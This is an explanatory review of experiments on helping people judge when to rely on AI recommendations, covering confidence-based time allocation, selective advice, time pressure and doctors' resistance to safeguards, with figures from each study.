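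The example also assumes that the safeguard works equally well on easy and hard cases. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, who might then correct fewer than 15% of its errors on them. The example treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although a hospital might accept several needless tests to avoid one missed cancer. It also assumes that users behave as before on cases without a safeguard. If a pause appears only when the AI is unsure, a doctor who sees no pause can infer that the AI is confident, as she can from a "normal" tag on a worklist, and she may look less carefully.

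### Allocating time by the AI's confidence

Rastogi and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time among cases. For a yes-or-no question, the expected accuracy on a case is

accuracy = P(AI right) × P(user agrees if AI is right) + P(AI wrong) × P(user disagrees if AI is wrong)

Extra time that makes people agree less often improves the second part and worsens the first. Ideally, people would spend the extra time on the AI's errors, but the program doesn't know which answers are wrong. The rule uses the AI's confidence instead:

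1. The program divides the cases into high-confidence and low-confidence groups.
2. It gives each high-confidence case the minimum time needed for a basic check.
3. It divides the remaining time equally among the low-confidence cases.

If people have an average of 17.5 seconds per case, they can spend the minimum of 10 seconds on most cases and the remaining time on the low-confidence ones. When half of the cases are low-confidence, each of those gets (17.5 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 25 seconds. When only a quarter are, each gets (17.5 − 0.75 × 10)/0.25 = 40 seconds.

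The researchers show that this rule is optimal if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The proof relies mainly on these conditions, and either could fail. The second would fail, for example, if another 15 seconds let a user catch an error on a high-confidence case.

In a second experiment, 479 people each judged 40 students. Participants saw three important facts that the AI lacked, so they had something to add. The results were:

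| | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time allocated by the rule | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, rule plus a "low" or "high" confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time. The rule by itself had almost no effect. Adding the confidence label significantly improved answers when the AI was wrong and unsure, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Since no group saw the label without the changes in timing, the label may have produced the whole improvement.

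One reason for the weak result is that the AI's confidence predicted its errors poorly. It was right on 70% of the high-confidence cases, which implies that it was right on half of the others. The low-confidence half therefore contained 10 of its 16 errors, only slightly more than the 8 expected by chance. Giving participants more time only when the AI was unsure may also have made them distrust it. They agreed with its high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for participants who had the same time for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses drew attention to the AI's weakest predictions and made it seem worse than it was.

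When the AI was wrong and unsure, even the best AI-assisted group did much worse than people who never saw its answer. In such cases, hiding the answer might work better than giving people more time with it.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a program that withholds its advice when the user seems likely to do better without it. In their version of Green and Chen's pretrial-release task, the user first estimates the defendant's risk, and a second model, called an *advising policy*, then determines whether to show her the algorithm's estimate. If she sees it, she can revise her own. Otherwise, her first estimate stands.

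To train the policy, Noti and Chen used 6,250 estimates that people had made without help in an earlier experiment. For each one, they noted whether the algorithm had been closer to the actual outcome. The policy learned to predict this from the defendant's details and the two estimates. The researchers then had 1,096 online participants judge 50 defendants each. Scores use the same formula as in Green and Chen's experiment, and the last column is similar to the weight of advice:

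| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Influence of advice when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the policy predicted it would help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The policy led to significantly better scores than showing advice on every case, although participants saw advice only 37% of the time. Showing advice on random cases did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases. The last row is an upper limit, since it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

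People gave advice much more weight when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. It appeared even among people who received advice at random, so good timing can't explain it in their case. The effect is useful if the program shows advice at the right moments, but it also makes a badly timed error more harmful.

People helped by the policy scored about the same as someone who ignored every file and always answered 30%. That person would have scored about 0.78, because about 33% of the defendants in the data had broken their release terms. The policy also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants wrongly rated 23% of defendants who kept their terms as high risk with the policy, compared with 38% when they always saw advice. But they wrongly rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low risk, up from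 42%, so a court might not consider the change an improvement.

Estimates of 0% give better evidence that withholding advice preserved some of people's own judgment. The algorithm never estimated 0%. People working without it did so 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates on average. People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time almost stopped answering 0%, even before they saw its estimate for that case. With the selective policy, people still answered 0% in 11.0% of cases. Selective advice may therefore limit the gradual imitation that asking people for their own estimate first can't prevent.

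### Taking the user's ability into account

To decide which cases get a safeguard, a designer needs to know how accurate the person is likely to be, as well as how uncertain the AI is. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of cases like the one on screen. A safeguard that encourages the doctor to think for herself makes sense if she is right on 80% of those cases, but it may lead her away from the better answer if she is right on only 40%.

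Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimate the user's chance of being right on each case and compare it with the AI's. Their task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method works as follows:

1. The user makes predictions for a small number of people.
2. The program infers rules that could explain her answers, such as a rule about education and working hours.
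3. She corrects any rules that don't match how she thinks.
4. For each new case, the program finds similar past cases with known answers, applies her rules to them and calculates how often the rules are right.

The researchers tried three ways of using the comparison: displaying both likelihoods, changing the workflow, or changing the recommendation. The approach deliberately uses anchoring to encourage reliance on the AI when it is more likely to be right, and cognitive forcing to encourage users to think for themselves when they are. In an experiment with 293 participants, all three methods led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved accuracy.

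The method requires many past cases with known answers, and it can't account for information missing from the data, such as a patient's earlier surgery. Because it uses anchoring on purpose, an error in the estimates also pushes the decision-maker toward the wrong answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used *offline reinforcement learning*, a method that uses records of past interactions to learn which action tends to work best in each situation. Their system chose among four types of assistance based on factors such as the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. It could aim for accurate decisions or for the user's learning, and learning proved harder to optimise. A hospital worried about lost skills might accept a few more errors by trainees if they learned from them, but it would need to decide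 how many more to accept.

A program could also adapt to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a 10-second pause after the AI's prediction for users who trust it too much. For those who trust it too little, the program displays "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the prediction, although the AI does no extra reasoning. Even if this message makes people rely on the AI more appropriately, it misleads them about how the system works, and a doctor who found out would have reason to distrust its other messages.

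### Time pressure

A safeguard that works in a calm experiment may not work in an emergency department. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through logical rules. Participants either had no AI, saw its recommendation from the start, saw it after giving their own answer, or got a random mix of these conditions.

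In their main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without time pressure. People who saw the recommendation from the start overrelied on it more and answered faster than the other groups, but only under time pressure. Without pressure, the researchers also found a scarcity effect, in which people in the mixed group overrelied more on the immediate recommendations than people who always had them. This effect was not significant under pressure, perhaps because everyone was already relying heavily on the AI.

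People's overreliance in the first half of the session predicted their overreliance in the second. In the mixed group, those who overrelied less were more accurate than both the AI and people working without it, but the others were not. Swaroop and colleagues suggest having people who overrely answer before they see the AI's recommendation, and showing it to the rest immediately when speed matters. This analysis was exploratory. To apply the suggestion, a hospital would need to see how each doctor responds to a fair number of AI errors, which are rare with a good system.

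### Effort in the wrong place

A program can also add effort by accident. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one.

People who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and other conditions. The extra work therefore made people more willing to agree without clearly making them more careful, which is a disadvantage in tasks where missed errors matter most.

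Many systems have this imbalance, because accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a written reason. A designer could ask for a brief reason for either choice, or put the extra step before the user chooses. Both options take longer, but they don't make agreeing easier than overriding.

### Why experts resist

In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied eye doctors at a Danish hospital who screen diabetes patients for retinal damage. An AI system marks each image green, yellow or red based on how many signs of damage it finds. When all of a patient's images were green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor recalled a green label on an image with a large tumour, a condition the system was not designed to detect. The system's uncertainty about retinal damage would not have helped select that image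 for a safeguard.

The researchers then showed six doctors a prototype that hid the labels until the doctor had entered an assessment. If she found an abnormality, the program asked her to explain it. If she found none but the AI did, the program showed her the AI's finding. Four of the six thought this last feature would help most in catching missed details.

The main objection was time. Each patient has ten images, so if hiding the labels meant spending 15 seconds on each one instead of 5, it would add about 100 seconds for a patient with no visible damage. Doctors also disliked writing explanations that largely repeated what they put in the patient's record. The program prompted them for an explanation only when they found something, which might have discouraged them from reporting minor abnormalities, as the correction field did in the emissions task.

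Some objections had more to do with status and competence. Several doctors said that the program seemed to be fact-checking them, when they were used to checking it. Three liked the idea, but others didn't think the AI was good enough to correct them. One doctor compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. Half of the doctors couldn't imagine the prototype making their diagnoses more accurate. They may have been overconfident, but the study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that they were wrong.

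One doctor suggested using the safeguards periodically, to start thinking for himself again during long screening sessions. Bach and colleagues recommend this, partly because doctors would feel less constantly checked. In the earlier example, using the safeguard on a random 80 of the 800 cases where the AI was confident would take 40 minutes and result in about one fewer correct answer overall. But if the safeguard required doctors to give their own estimate first, the hospital would get a sample of independent judgments on these cases, which it could use to look for errors that the AI's own uncertainty doesn't reveal.

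### Effects over repeated use

These experiments mostly cover a single session, and Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment took about 30 minutes on average. A doctor may use the same system for years, and a pause that prompts her to think on the tenth case may only distract her on the thousandth. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* suggests that people may interpret delays differently once they know a system better, so any effect that depends on the AI seeming thoughtful could fade.

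A safeguard can do more harm than good even while it still helps users correct some errors. Suppose that, in the example's 200 uncertain cases, users correct 4% of the additional errors instead of 15%, and still lose 2% of the right answers. They would then gain 2.4 correct answers and lose 2.8, and the safeguard would still take 1.7 hours.

Other effects might grow with use. Noti and Chen found that over 50 cases, participants' first estimates more often matched or beat the algorithm's if the policy chose when to show advice. As this happened, the policy showed advice less often. However, people's estimates improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants did. Habits can also outlast the conditions that created them. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 participants, people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the pressure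 ended.

Bach and colleagues say there is little evidence on the lasting effects of techniques for reducing bias, though they cite several studies lasting up to eight weeks that found benefits. A hospital could collect its own evidence by switching a safeguard on for randomly chosen cases over several months. For both the first and last months, it could compare how often doctors corrected the AI's wrong answers and rejected its right ones with and without the safeguard. If the difference in corrections shrank while the difference in rejections stayed the same, the hospital could limit the safeguard to fewer cases or drop it.
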